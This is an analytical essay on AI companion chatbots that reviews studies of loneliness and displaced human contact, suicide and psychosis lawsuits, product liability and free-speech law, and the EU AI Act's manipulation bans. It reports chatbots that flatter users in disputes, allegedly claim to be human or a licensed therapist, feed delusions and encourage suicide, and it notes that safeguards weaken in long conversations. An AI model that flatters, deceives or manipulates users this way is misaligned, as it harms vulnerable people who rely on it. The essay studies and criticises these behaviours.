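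In the conversations Nguyen and colleagues read, attachment to an AI turned out differently for two women. One confided in a character called Lexa about her stepfather and her unsupportive mother. Lexa encouraged her to talk to other people as well, and she said that doing so had helped. She also told Lexa that she would always love it. The other woman credited her AI partner with keeping her alive, but worried that it was losing interest in her and felt guilty for not spending more time with it.

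## Whether AI displaces human relationships

Lexa encouraged her user to talk to other people, but many critics of AI companions expect people who confide in software to see less of one another. Their displacement argument has three premises:

1. The time and attention people give to AI come at the expense of other people.
2. AI does not supply what human contact supplies.
3. Using AI makes people treat others worse.

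Any of these can be true without the others. Reading a long novel may keep someone from her friends for a week without making her unkind to them, and two minutes of bad advice from a chatbot could prolong a quarrel between sisters who see each other every day. If all three are true, other people lose as well as users. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that when someone turns from family and friends to an AI companion, the family and friends also lose company and support.

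Defenders reply that AI supplements human contact or lets people rehearse it. Late in the evening, when she might not want to disturb a friend, Ruth uses an AI to rehearse a talk with her manager. If she would otherwise have watched television, her friends have lost nothing, and the talk may go better.

### Time taken from other people

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they treated them as companions and how readily they confided in them. The later survey also asked how much time people had spent with others in person each day over the past week. Users who scored higher on any of the three measures spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing.

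Both links are weak. People who scored one standard deviation higher on intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, the part of the link between chatbots and wellbeing that runs through time with people:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

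Even if heavier use causes people to have less company, and having less company lowers their wellbeing, a user whose usage is one standard deviation above average would lose only about a fortieth of a standard deviation of wellbeing this way. That is roughly 0.03 points on the survey's seven-point scale.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, because the link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for it. But lower in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the estimated total effect, leaving a remainder of −0.06. Also, only one of the seven questions in the intensity score is about how long people chat each day. Others are about whether people are proud of using chatbots or would be sorry to lose them, which is closer to attachment than to time spent.

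The timing of the questions makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Suppose a man's closest friend moves abroad before the second survey. He then sees fewer people, feels worse and talks to Character.AI more, so his answers fit the displacement argument even though the chatbot did not cause him to see fewer people. The researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen for anyone. They simulated how much people might have used chatbots between the surveys. The link between chatbot use and lower wellbeing persisted, but it weakened as the simulated use approached people's use at the first survey. The link would weaken in this way if recent chatbot use lowered wellbeing, but also if a recent misfortune caused both the use and the unhappiness.

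Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had been less happy. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences statistically, but they had no data on what happened later to the people who dropped out. The true link is stronger than the estimate if many of the heaviest users among them had given up their friends, and it may be weaker if those users had grown bored with chatbots and gone out more.

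A much larger randomised trial gives firmer evidence. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the trial, which was reported in a working paper from the economics research network CESifo. Half of 12,365 French adults held personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days while the rest lived as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but they ate more meals alone, spent less time in person with friends and family, and reported more loneliness and lower life satisfaction.

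Because the researchers decided who used the chatbot, a friend's move abroad cannot explain the difference. Osmonbekov reports the direction of these changes but not their size. They may be small, since a trial with about 6,000 people in each group can reliably detect differences of a twentieth of a standard deviation. Participants were also assigned to have the conversations. People who have to fit chatbot conversations into their day may give up more time with others than people who open a chatbot when nobody else is free.

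Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggests that some conversations with AI prolong brooding or reinforce grievances, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. If he is right, even a short chat could keep a user from spending an evening with friends, and measuring only the time people spend with AI would miss most of the effect.

Other trials are less suited to detecting whether chatbots reduce the time people spend with each other. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, for instance, everyone used ChatGPT, so there was no group without a chatbot for comparison. The French result makes it likely that regular personal conversations with AI take some time from other people, but nothing so far shows that they take much.

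### Does loneliness come first?

People may also turn to chatbots because they already have nobody to talk to. To find out whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first, Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia every four months for a year. Of these, 979 completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

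The answer depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, isolation and chatbot use seemed to influence each other. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people whose use increased felt more isolated at the next survey. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but more chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected.

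The evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. The broader measure is more stable than the single question, so four months may be too short for chatbot use to change it. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory, so the result for the single question may instead be due to chance. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk says the effects on emotional isolation and on chatbot use are both small and similar in size. He also warns against calling them a spiral, since other changes in people's lives could be both making them lonelier and leading them to use chatbots.

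An earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users suggests that the link between use and wellbeing varies from person to person. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use went with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in, especially if they came to the app for companionship. Intense users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful scored well on wellbeing. The survey covered a single point in time, so the app may have attracted people who were already unhappy. People with few friends also have little company to give up, so their low wellbeing is unlikely to come from spending less time with others.

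### What human contact supplies

Spending time with AI instead of friends would matter less if both were equally good for people. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a preregistered trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a chatbot named Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. The researchers had instructed Sam to listen actively, validate feelings and show care. Loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media.

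UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students did feel less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam's messages also contained more empathy than the peers' messages. But students offered less empathy to Sam than to one another, and Li suspects this is why the peers eased loneliness more, because people feel they matter when they can support someone else. The trial did not test this explanation. Doing so would require varying how much support students could give, for example by pairing some of them with a peer who listened but never confided anything.

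A fellow student also has practical advantages over a chatbot, such as being able to meet for lunch. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. Most participants were not very lonely to begin with, so the trial provides little evidence about people who are.

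Other experiments seem to contradict this result. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points after talking to the chatbot and by 7.1 after talking to the person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing raised loneliness by 4.9 points. But only 54 people talked to the chatbot and 46 to another person, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two groups.

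De Freitas and colleagues also examined why the chatbot helped. They gave the same language model different instructions, so that some people talked to a caring companion and others to a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses. The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1. People rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and this difference seemed to explain most of the companion's advantage.

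The length of the studies explains part of the apparent contradiction. When De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to the companion every day for a week, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but it declined at least as fast in a control group that only answered the questions, so there is no sign that the daily relief added up. Comparisons with journaling show a similar difference between short and long studies. De Freitas reports in his later review that companions relieve loneliness more than journaling does in the moment, but in the student trial Sam had no advantage over a journal after two weeks.

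The human partners also differed. Participants in the 15-minute experiment were paired with an anonymous online worker they would probably never speak to again, while those in the student trial were paired with someone at their own university and had two weeks to become friends.

| Study | What the chatbot was compared with | When loneliness was measured | Result for the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|
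| De Freitas and colleagues, one session | A stranger, YouTube or doing nothing | Right after 15 minutes | Fell about as much as with a stranger |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Only answering questions | Before and after each session | Fell after each session, with no sign of a build-up |
| Li | A fellow student or a journal | After two weeks | Fell no more than with a journal |
| French trial (Osmonbekov) | Life as usual | After four weeks | Rose |

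Together, these studies suggest that a chatbot can give people the comfort of being listened to, and that a stranger may offer no more than this in a 15-minute conversation. Over weeks, people seem to gain more from talking to a person, at least when that person could become part of their lives.

Elizabeth Dunn, who was senior author on the student study, says that AI companions might still be valuable for people with fewer opportunities to meet others, such as the elderly. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. But people who only answered questions for a week also reported less loneliness, so a pilot needs a comparison group to show that the chatbot made the difference.

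### How people treat others afterwards

Someone who has quarrelled with a friend might ask a chatbot who was right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Training models for approval encourages such answers.

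Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of flattering replies in three experiments with 2,405 people. Two experiments asked people to imagine themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or non-flattering model for eight turns. Flattery made people less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes and 10% lower in the real ones. The 10% difference, about half a point on a seven-point scale, is the most relevant to everyday life. People who got flattering replies also became surer that they had been right, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

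Flattering replies may have this effect because they leave the other person out. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that the flattering model mentioned the other party and their point of view less often. Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that a human wrote the reply significantly changed the effect. Flattery from a friend might therefore do similar damage.

It is unclear how much worse AI advice is than the advice people would otherwise get. The human answers in the comparison came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, who risk little by being blunt with a stranger. Friends who hear one side of a quarrel may well take that side more often than they do. The experiments also had no group that received no advice, so part of the difference between the groups may come from frank replies making people more willing to make peace. Nobody checked whether the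 participants later apologised. The results show that one flattering conversation can make people less willing to make peace, but the experiments did not test the effects of repeated use, such as when one partner in a marriage takes every argument to a chatbot.

Ordinary companionship seems to have less effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a questionnaire score that includes belonging to a community and satisfaction with shared activities. The groups also did not differ in how they thought the daily task had affected their relationships.

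This null result is limited because the trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more. The word games also took ten minutes, so the comparison could not reveal any harm from lost time. The researchers relied on what people said about their social lives and did not observe how they treated anyone.

The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one and two weeks, though not after three. Chatting may have made them more eager to see people, which would support the view that AI supplements human contact. It may also have left them wanting something Replika could not give. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika were more likely to say that it had improved their relationships, but their social health scores were no different, so the improvement may have been mostly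 subjective.

Flattering advice can therefore make people behave worse in a particular dispute, or at least intend to. There is little evidence so far that talking to AI makes people worse friends or partners in general.

### Practice for human relationships

Some users believe AI has made them better partners. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI in early adulthood. Participants said they had learned to communicate better and were clearer about what they wanted from a partner. Some felt more confident about waiting for someone who would treat them well. But participants also reported less interest in dating people and described their AI relationship as a drug they could not quit.

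A sample of sixteen volunteers cannot show how common any of this is, and higher standards are hard to judge from outside. A woman who has put up with contemptuous boyfriends may be right to expect more, but she may also come to expect a partner who answers immediately at any hour and never needs to talk about his own day. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI companions could make the give and take of human relationships feel like hard work by comparison.

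What users learn from a chatbot probably depends on what they practise with it. Ruth can rehearse with Tom how to ask for a pay rise, because the hard part is finding the words and saying them calmly. She gets less practice at noticing that a friend is upset or at giving way when two people want different things. In the student trial, people showed the chatbot less empathy than they showed a peer, so they also got less practice at caring for someone.

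None of the trials here tests whether rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot helps. A researcher could ask people who are dreading such a conversation to practise it with a chatbot, with a friend or not at all, and then ask the other person in the real conversation how it went. The other person's view matters because flattery can make people overestimate how well they are doing.

### Could a relationship with AI have value of its own?

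The displacement argument concerns how well AI substitutes for people, but people can also value an AI companion for other reasons, as they do novels or dogs. Someone might enjoy its jokes and stories, or find that describing her day to it helps her understand what happened.

Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, doubts that such conversations create real connection. He tells Osmonbekov that they do not give people the sense of being known by another person, because "there's nothing there". This objection is stronger for some benefits of friendship than for others. Being loved requires somebody who loves you, so if nobody is there, a user who feels loved is mistaken. But a joke is just as funny whoever wrote it, and a diary can help its owner think without understanding anything. Epley's objection would also be weaker if AI systems came to have experiences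 of their own.

Much therefore depends on what users believe they are getting. De Freitas and colleagues quote an advertisement promising that Replika will make people feel heard "because it genuinely cares about you". A user who keeps talking to Replika because she believes this has been misled about what she values in it. If she knows that it is software and likes it anyway, she has not been misled in this way, and her friends have little reason to complain as long as she still spends time with them.

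Li's suggestion about giving support points to a part of relationships that is harder for AI to replace. People want to help others as well as receive comfort. Some users look after their AI companions and worry about leaving them alone, but if the software feels nothing, their care helps nobody. A user could spend years being kind to a character while a neighbour who needed the same kindness went without it.

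The case for AI companionship is strongest for someone who has no company to lose. If a housebound man has no visitors, talking to a chatbot takes no time away from friends, and if it makes him less lonely for part of each evening, he benefits even if the loneliness returns the next day. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger says such temporary relief cannot replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing". The risk is that his children or the local council will decide he now has someone to talk to and stop trying to arrange visits. He would then miss out on human company because of the chatbot, even though he never chose it over a person.

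## Severe harm and legal liability

Some families have gone to court over deaths, psychotic episodes and violence that they blame on chatbots. These harms are more severe than a loss of family contact, which can probably be restored. Such cases are rare compared with the number of people who use AI, and an experiment that measures average wellbeing would almost certainly miss them.

### What makes a user vulnerable

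Vulnerability depends on how a person's state of mind interacts with the chatbot's behaviour. A child may know that a character is software without understanding what that means. Someone in a suicidal crisis may feel differently by morning, but a careless reply can do irreversible harm within an hour. If a man believes that strangers are following him, a friend he tells would doubt it and perhaps suggest a doctor, but if a sycophantic model agrees with him, he has one less reason to question the belief. Isolation makes each of these risks worse because nobody else sees the conversation or contradicts what the chatbot says.

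Under these conditions, adults can be vulnerable as well as minors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose families have brought wrongful death claims against OpenAI. An adult who is coping well may be in crisis a few months later, so an age check can protect only some of the people at risk.

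Safeguards may also be weakest for those who need them most. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT may eventually give an answer that goes against its safeguards when a conversation runs long. Isolated and manic users are probably more likely than others to have very long conversations.

### A small rate and a very large number

In the British trials, a month of using warm AI had no detectable effect on average emotional health. But if a chatbot made one user in 1,000 worse by three standard deviations, a catastrophic decline, without affecting the others, the average would fall by only 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.003 standard deviations. That is far too little for those trials to detect. If the other 999 users each gained about 0.003 standard deviations, the average would not fall at all. At that rate of harm, a trial of 3,500 people would include three or four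 who were harmed, and a product with 1.2 billion users would harm 1.2 million.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often troubling conversations occur, and the table gives the estimated shares. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The last column assumes that the same shares hold for today's users.

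| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows cannot be added because some people show more than one sign. The estimates are also imprecise, since a system that looks for something rare produces many false alarms. If 1,500 of a million users are in a suicidal crisis, a detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. More than four in ten of its alarms would be false.

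More fundamentally, the table counts people in distress but does not measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse. Many would have been suicidal anyway. Some probably told ChatGPT what they had told nobody else, and got a sensible answer that directed them to a doctor or a helpline. The harm depends on how often the answer is bad. If 1% of the 1.8 million people got a dangerous reply, that would be 18,000 people a week, but nobody has published the real figure.

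OpenAI reports that, in deliberately difficult tests, its automated graders judged 91% of the updated GPT-5's replies about suicide and self-harm acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. Those rates do not apply to ordinary conversations. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time. Some American states now require companion chatbots to follow a protocol in conversations about suicide and self-harm.

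### Three lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide the following February. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleges that he became addicted within months, believed he was in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*, spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. According to her complaint, many characters insisted they were real people, and one he talked to claimed to be a licensed therapist. His actual therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media.

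The companies asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, an American court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) therefore made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. It let most claims continue, including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. It also thought the complaint plausibly accused Google of knowingly helping to distribute a defective product. It dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

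ABC17 News reported that in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence, the defendants settled with Garcia and with the families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Companies settle to avoid legal costs and publicity as well as a loss in court, so the settlement is not evidence that the app caused the death.

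Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, they allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage from his conversations and that a design meant to hold his attention conflicted with the company's safety rules. OpenAI denies causing his death. In its formal answer, it said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot.

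Besides the trouble with long conversations, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because the software that screens messages underestimated how serious they were. This admission was about the product in general, not Adam's case. By early 2026, the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective, or whether it caused his death.

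In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the plaintiff claims that ChatGPT's design fed the delusions of a mentally ill man who killed his mother and himself. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the case because a similar one was under way in a state court. A judge refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue in federal court but does not decide the merits of the plaintiff's claims.

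Many more cases are pending. In February 2026, a San Francisco court consolidated twelve suits against OpenAI so that one court can handle the questions they share, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in a court in their own state. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints share long identical passages. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say it has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse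 OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that it manipulates users to build dependency.

The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

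OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". It said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general joined the litigation against Meta in 2023. Florida and British Columbia had already sued OpenAI, in June and September respectively.

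A state that sues for deception has an easier task than a bereaved family in one respect, because it usually has to prove that the company misled consumers, not that a chatbot caused a particular death. But it must still show that what OpenAI said about safety was false or misleading, and a promise of "safeguards" is harder to prove false than a promise of safety because it claims less.

### Is a chatbot a product?

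The families prefer to call a chatbot a product because makers of defective products are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for the injuries their products cause even if they were careful. Someone injured by a service generally has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

The companies' best argument is that the alleged harm came from words. Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products, even when a parent blamed a death on a video game or on *Dungeons & Dragons*. On this reasoning, a conversation is no more defective than a novel that upsets a reader. According to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google also argues that product liability is a poor fit for a chatbot because its output changes with every exchange.

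The families answer that they are suing over the app, not the ideas it expresses. In Garcia's case, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida largely agreed, holding that Character.AI is a product to the extent that her claims arise from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks. The court relied partly on an earlier Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the Lyft app had distracted the driver. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design rather than anything it expressed.

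The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a taxi app, because much of a chatbot's design consists of a tendency to produce certain kinds of sentences. A missing age check is clearly design and a single sentence about suicide is clearly content, but if training made a companion plead with users whenever they tried to leave, the plea would be both. The Florida court counted characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering, as design, which suggests that trained habits of speech could count too.

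### What makes the design defective?

American courts use two main tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and the plaintiff must usually show that a safer design was feasible.

Plaintiffs can point to many alternative designs. A chatbot can check ages, stop claiming to be human and end a role-play when someone mentions suicide. OpenAI estimated that a single update cut replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80%, which helps the plaintiffs' case. However, rules of evidence often restrict the use of later improvements to prove that an earlier version was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them.

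The companies can reply that a jury sees the one person who died but none of the people the same design helped. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, makes this argument against strict liability. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he warns that it could discourage systems that are "on net, vastly beneficial". His argument is strongest against a rule that made companies pay for every injury. It is weaker against a test that weighs risks and benefits, and it hardly applies to a fix that leaves no user worse off, such as stopping a character from claiming to be a licensed therapist.

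### How can anyone prove causation when the user was already unwell?

A plaintiff must show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct, though that conduct need not be the only cause. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, for which others are liable only if they had a duty to prevent it, as a hospital does for a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that the companies had no custody of her son. The court accepted another basis for a duty, that the companies had released a product with a foreseeable risk that they could control.

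The companies' strongest defense is that a plaintiff was already ill before first talking to the chatbot. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a plaintiff with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that people with bipolar disorder have manic episodes without using a chatbot.

Statistics may not help him much. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 people with his condition have a severe episode in a given year without a chatbot, and 1,500 do with one. The chatbot then causes 500 of the 1,500 episodes, or a third. Writing *r* for the ratio of the two rates, here 1.5, the share is

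(*r* − 1) ÷ *r* = 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33%

Suppose 1,500 users of a chatbot suffer severe harm, and the chatbot caused it in 500 of them. In a civil court, each plaintiff must show that the chatbot more likely than not caused their harm. On these numbers alone, all 1,500 would lose, because the chance that the chatbot harmed any one of them is only one in three. The statistics would favour the plaintiffs only if the chatbot more than doubled the rate of harm, and no study seems to have measured such a rate for any chatbot.

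Transcripts can show what statistics cannot, such as that a man doubted a belief until the chatbot confirmed it, or that the chatbot encouraged him after he described a plan. They can also help the company by showing that the chatbot urged the user to call a doctor, as OpenAI says Adam Raine's do. Transcripts also bear on what the company could have known. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is harder to maintain if a company's own software had flagged the messages as dangerous.

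### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, including the right to receive speech. Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to read what its characters write, just as they have a right to play video games with scripted characters. This argument does not require software to have rights. If chatbot replies had no protection, a government could ban replies that criticised it, which would harm the people who wanted to read them.

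Garcia replied that speech needs someone who means to express something, and that nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words. The court was not persuaded by the comparison with video games, because the companies had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. It said it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that they are. This left the question open, though news coverage sometimes reported it as a ruling that chatbots have no free speech protection.

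Civil liberties groups objected to the decision. FIRE, which campaigns for free expression, argues that it departs from a tradition of extending the First Amendment to each new medium. The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, both digital rights groups, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The court did not allow one, and the case then settled, so no appeals court has ruled on the First Amendment question in Garcia.

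Even winning this point might not protect the companies, because people can be liable for what they say. In July 2026 a court ordered Google to defend a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI produced about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Protection would probably matter most when a chatbot expressed a dark but lawful idea, and least when it lied about being human or the complaint concerned a missing age check.

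### What carries over from addictive feeds

Courts first addressed many of these questions in suits over social media. In 2023, a California court decided that Facebook was more like a service than a product. Later that year, a federal court considered features separately and found that some alleged defects resembled defects in physical goods. The Florida court cited both rulings. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the product liability claims but let negligence claims continue.

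The Los Angeles cases went to trial first, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube and awarded a young woman $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. Meta reached a large settlement with states in August, and Newsroom America puts the total won from the company through consumer protection claims at $942 million. That month, a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires parental consent for algorithmic feeds shown to children. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told the companies that algorithms that predict what will interest a user are not protected speech.

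The Los Angeles verdict suggests that families can win without persuading a court that software is a product. It also shows that jurors will blame a company for features such as endless scroll even when a young user had other troubles. But a verdict binds only the parties to the case, and companies can appeal.

A federal law known as Section 230 generally shields websites from liability for what other people post, and it has defeated some of the claims about social media feeds. It probably protects chatbot companies less, because a chatbot writes its own replies. The defendants in Garcia relied mainly on the First Amendment instead.

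Design is easier to separate from speech in lawsuits over social media feeds than in lawsuits over chatbots. Lawyers can challenge endless scroll without mentioning any post, but the worst allegations against chatbots concern what they wrote. The injuries also differ. Feed cases mostly concern months of compulsive use, and a jury can judge a feature by its effects on many teenagers. A case about a death after a chatbot conversation may depend on a few replies to one person, and two juries that read the same transcript could disagree about whether those replies mattered.

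## European law on manipulation

The European Union has banned some manipulative AI in advance, whereas courts in the American lawsuits decide after an injury whether a company should pay for it. Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited harmful manipulation and deception (Article 5(1)(a)) and the harmful exploitation of vulnerable groups (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans apply only where significant harm occurs or is reasonably likely, so they probably don't cover most emotional pressure by chatbots. Consumer law has a lower threshold, and the European Commission proposed strengthening it in November 2026.

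### What Article 5(1)(a) requires

The ban on manipulation has four conditions, and a regulator must establish all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
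4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define manipulative techniques or significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the fullest interpretation, but they are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Subliminal techniques work outside conscious awareness, for instance by flashing an image too briefly for viewers to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The broadest category is purposefully manipulative techniques, which aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or psychological weaknesses. These techniques need not be hidden, and the ban also protects people who know they are being influenced but cannot resist.

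The European Commission reads the word "purposefully" loosely enough that the ban can apply even if no human intended to manipulate anyone. A system may, for example, learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because the people who rate its replies approve of them. For legal purposes, then, a chatbot can manipulate people without having intentions. Behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm. A company that trained its model to prolong sessions and never tested how it responds when users say goodbye would have trouble relying on this exception.

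For the third condition, the Commission borrows from consumer law. A regulator does not have to show that the technique has already changed anyone's behaviour, only that it is likely or able to do so. The regulator usually considers the effect on an average member of the group the system affects. When a system tailors its influence to one person, the regulator can consider the effect on that person instead, which matters for an AI companion that has stored a year of someone's confessions. The impairment must be substantial, and lawful persuasion and minor influences do not count.

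Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. The guidelines list factors to weigh: how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether repeated acts add up. However, the effect on each individual must itself be significant, so a regulator cannot add up one lost minute for each of a million users and call the total significant.

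Harm is "reasonably likely" if there is a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The Commission gives particular weight to whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company is not responsible for harm caused by events in a user's life that it could not know about.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities people have because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the prohibition to apply, there must also be distorted behaviour and significant harm, but the person's ability to make an informed decision need not be impaired. The Commission explains that the people this provision protects already have less capacity to make such decisions.

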